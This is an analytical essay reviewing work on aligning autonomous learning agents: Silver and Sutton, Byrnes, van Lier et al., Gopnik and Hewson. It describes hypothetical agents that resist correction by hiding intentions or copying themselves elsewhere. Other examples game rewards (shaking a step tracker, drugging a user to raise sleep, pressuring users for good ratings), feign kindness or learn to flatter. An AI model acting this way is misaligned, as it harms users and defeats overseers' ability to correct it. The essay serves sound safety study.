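*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues for giving agents much more freedom. Like Hughes and colleagues, Silver and Sutton think human data alone is not enough. AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from real results, such as a proof that passes the check, rather than from an expert's opinion of a plan. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it.

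To keep people in charge, they propose adjusting the reward on two levels. The agent maximises a combination of measurable signals, and the system changes that combination according to how satisfied the user is. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might begin as:

*r* = 0.8 × steps + 0.2 × sleep

Each signal ranges from 0 to 1. If the user complains of exhaustion, the weights might change to 0.3 for steps and 0.7 for sleep.

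Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that act for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that less human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment breaks or society changes, and it can detect when it is upsetting people. People can correct a bad reward by trial and error before it does great damage, although there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Collecting experience in the physical world also takes time, which may slow self-improvement.

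That last benefit disappears when an agent learns inside a computer, as AlphaProof did. Silver makes a different safety argument in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), saying that developing agents in simulations will let researchers see how the agents treat others, including less intelligent ones. But simulations run much faster than physical experience, as Andrew Barto, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, notes in IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*. Relying on Silver's new safeguard therefore means losing the earlier one.

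Byrnes replied to Silver and Sutton in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, and that trial and error works for now. If an agent misbehaves, its developers switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Cursor fixed its coding model's exploits in much the same way. Byrnes expects the method to fail once agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere if it expected its programmers to stop it.

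He also argues that adjusting the weights does not help if every available reward is unsafe. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. If real walking scores 0.5 and the shaker scores 1, the shaker earns more whether the weight on steps is 0.8 or 0.3. Removing steps from the reward would leave sleep, which the agent could increase by drugging the user. If the reward included the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into giving good ratings.

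Byrnes thinks an agent trained this way would be indifferent to people by default. It could learn what they want without coming to want it too, as a hunter learns what an animal will do. He thinks today's language models are different because they pick up human tendencies from text. Silver's approach would remove much of that influence, since its appeal is that it does not depend on human knowledge.

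Byrnes says we could be "all-but-certain" that a powerful agent of this type was only pretending to be kind, unless somebody invents a better technique. The evidence does not justify that much confidence, because nobody has tested an agent as capable as the one he describes. A reader of the essay commented that reinforcement might instead produce a collection of habits and aversions, as it seems to in people. Byrnes answered that a callous agent would be dangerous whether or not it was thinking about its reward. He also noted that an agent that keeps learning gets feedback each time it tries something unfamiliar. Its mistakes in new situations therefore matter most when they are irreversible, or when it avoids the situations that would correct it.

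Researchers could test Byrnes's prediction by letting simulated agents of different abilities discover that developers plan to change their reward. If more capable agents did more to prevent the change, trial and error would become less reliable as it became more important. Byrnes believes that a safe reward probably exists, but that nobody has a convincing plan for one.

### Acceptable misalignment

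Full alignment is impossible both in theory and in practice, according to van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*. They reject the idea of building robots that are moral agents in their own right, because this might require something like consciousness and the robots could still choose different values. Teaching robots a set of human values runs into four problems:

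- Nobody can choose the values on behalf of everyone.
- A short list of values leaves too much open to interpretation, and a long one may contain conflicts.
- People's values change.
- Engineers may be unable to convey those values in all their complexity.

These problems do not establish that alignment is impossible. The first two show that a robot cannot satisfy everyone in a society that disagrees. But if alignment means matching what the people responsible for a system intend, those people may well agree with each other, especially about a narrow task. Changing values are a problem only if the robot fails to keep up, and the last problem is only that engineers might fail. The paper's argument would work just as well with the weaker claim that nobody can currently verify that an open-ended learner is fully aligned and will remain so.

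People then have to decide how much risk to accept after taking precautions. Van Lier and colleagues compare this to building a playground. Children will fall, so designers lower the climbing frames and soften the ground. The remaining risk is acceptable under three conditions. It has to be *limited*, which depends on how likely, severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it could affect. It has to be *justified*, which depends partly on who bears it and whether they had a real choice. And the judgement has to be *modifiable*, because conditions change. For instance, hotter summers have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

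The paper proposes introducing robots in four stages, shown here with a household robot as an illustration:

| Stage | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System alignment | Test the robot and make its appearance match its abilities | Remove eyes that cannot see |
| Context alignment | Have experts decide where it may work, and on what conditions | Allow kitchens but not nurseries |
| Normative alignment | Try it in an organisation and phase out unwanted behaviour | Stop it entering occupied hotel rooms |
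| Individual alignment | Let owners teach it within the limits set so far | Show it where the plates go |

People can return to an earlier stage or stop. The third stage produces an "authorized envelope" of behaviours that robots in private homes may learn. The paper does not explain how engineers would keep a learning robot inside this envelope, which is a large part of the original alignment problem.

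Trials also provide less reassurance than they seem to. Suppose 50 robots work in hotels for a year without harming anyone. At 95% confidence, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 6% per robot per year. In 100,000 homes, that would mean up to 6,000 incidents a year. This calculation also assumes that the robots behave at home as they did in the hotels, although they would still be learning.

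Van Lier and colleagues find the example of animals encouraging. Owners cannot predict everything a dog will do, but they know roughly what it can and cannot do, and the authorities can remove a dangerous dog. However, a software update could give every robot of a model the same bad habit, whereas a dog's bad habit stays with that dog. The comparison also becomes less useful as a system's abilities grow, because people can no longer say with confidence what it cannot do. The paper covers robots and leaves systems based on language models to future work.

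### Raising autonomous learners

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Gopnik points out that parents and other caregivers have always had to raise intelligent, independent beings who share their values but may also reject them. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations valued and give children a protected place to experiment. Because each generation faces new conditions, children need the freedom to develop new goals. In Gopnik's view, an AI system that could never question its goals would not be truly intelligent.

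Gopnik thinks people should increase a system's freedom gradually as it learns, and should not expect to control it forever. If truly autonomous systems ever emerge, she thinks people will have to care for them instead of merely using them. Van Lier and colleagues regard robots as tools and would remove features that make them seem like friends. Dupoux and colleagues also worry that people will trust humanlike systems too much, but they raise a concern closer to Gopnik's as well, that people may have moral obligations towards a system if it learns from internal signals that work like pain or fear.

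The comparison with children assumes that the learner can respond to care. Most children are born with social drives that make other people's approval and happiness matter to them. Byrnes suspects that programmers would have to build such drives into an AI system, and says that nobody yet understands how they work in the brain.

Byrnes suggests that if programmers succeeded, they might let these systems decide what is good, much as people entrust the future to the next generation. A reader of his essay objected that trusting the next generation has been acceptable only because later generations could repair earlier mistakes, whereas a powerful AI system might do something nobody could undo. Byrnes acknowledged this flaw and defended the plan only as perhaps the least bad option.

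Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, tries to specify a caring drive. He worries about a system that has selfish or merely curious drives and also gets rewards for appearing helpful, because it could learn to seem selfless while seeking power. His remedy is an intrinsic reward for kindness, which he defines as maximising another person's reward. For a language model, training would work like this:

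1. The model replies to a message.
2. It writes the other person's next message itself.
3. A program swaps the names, so that the model sees the conversation from the other side.
4. The model learns from the reward it would have received in the other person's place.

Hewson reports no experiments and acknowledges that the method assumes other people share the model's preferences. Suppose someone asks for an honest opinion of a business plan. The model might predict a reward of 0.9 for praise and 0.4 for criticism, while the person would value praise at 0.2 and criticism at 0.8. The model would then learn to flatter, and because it also writes the person's response, nothing in the conversation would correct the mistake. Hewson also notes that the model considers only the person it is talking to, so it might help that person harm someone else.

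### Disagreements about facts and about risk

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much freedom to allow. Suppose more freedom brings a benefit *B* if the system stays aligned and a harm *H* if it does not. On average, allowing it is worthwhile if the probability of misalignment is below:

*B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the highest acceptable probability of harm is 10%. If it would be 99 times as large, the limit is 1%. Someone who puts the probability at 5% would allow the freedom in the first case and refuse it in the second.

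Silver and Sutton disagree with Byrnes mainly about the facts. They expect people to be able to keep correcting an agent's reward, and he expects capable agents to prevent it. Experiments could show who is right, although the decisive ones may need agents that are dangerous to build. Other factual questions are when fully autonomous learners will arrive and whether engineers can give a machine something like human care for others.

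Sheth et al. and van Lier et al. agree on more of the facts. Both expect systems to behave in ways nobody foresaw and want safeguards before wide use. They differ in emphasis on how much people should learn from controlled use in society. Van Lier et al. treat the introduction of robots as a social experiment, and a community cannot decide whether to take part in one on evidence alone. Both groups agree that a low probability does not make catastrophic harm acceptable. If Byrnes is right about how bad the worst outcome could be, their standard would rule out the agents he describes.

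The formula also adds up benefits and harms as if they fell on the same people. A hotel might save money with a robot that occasionally injures a cleaner. Measuring the injuries more accurately would not show that the cleaner should bear the risk.

It therefore matters who decides. Sheth and colleagues want companies and governments to consult the public, and van Lier and colleagues would involve experts and the people affected. Silver and Sutton let the user's goals and satisfaction shape the reward, which gives no say to other people the agent affects, such as a visitor whose bag it searches.
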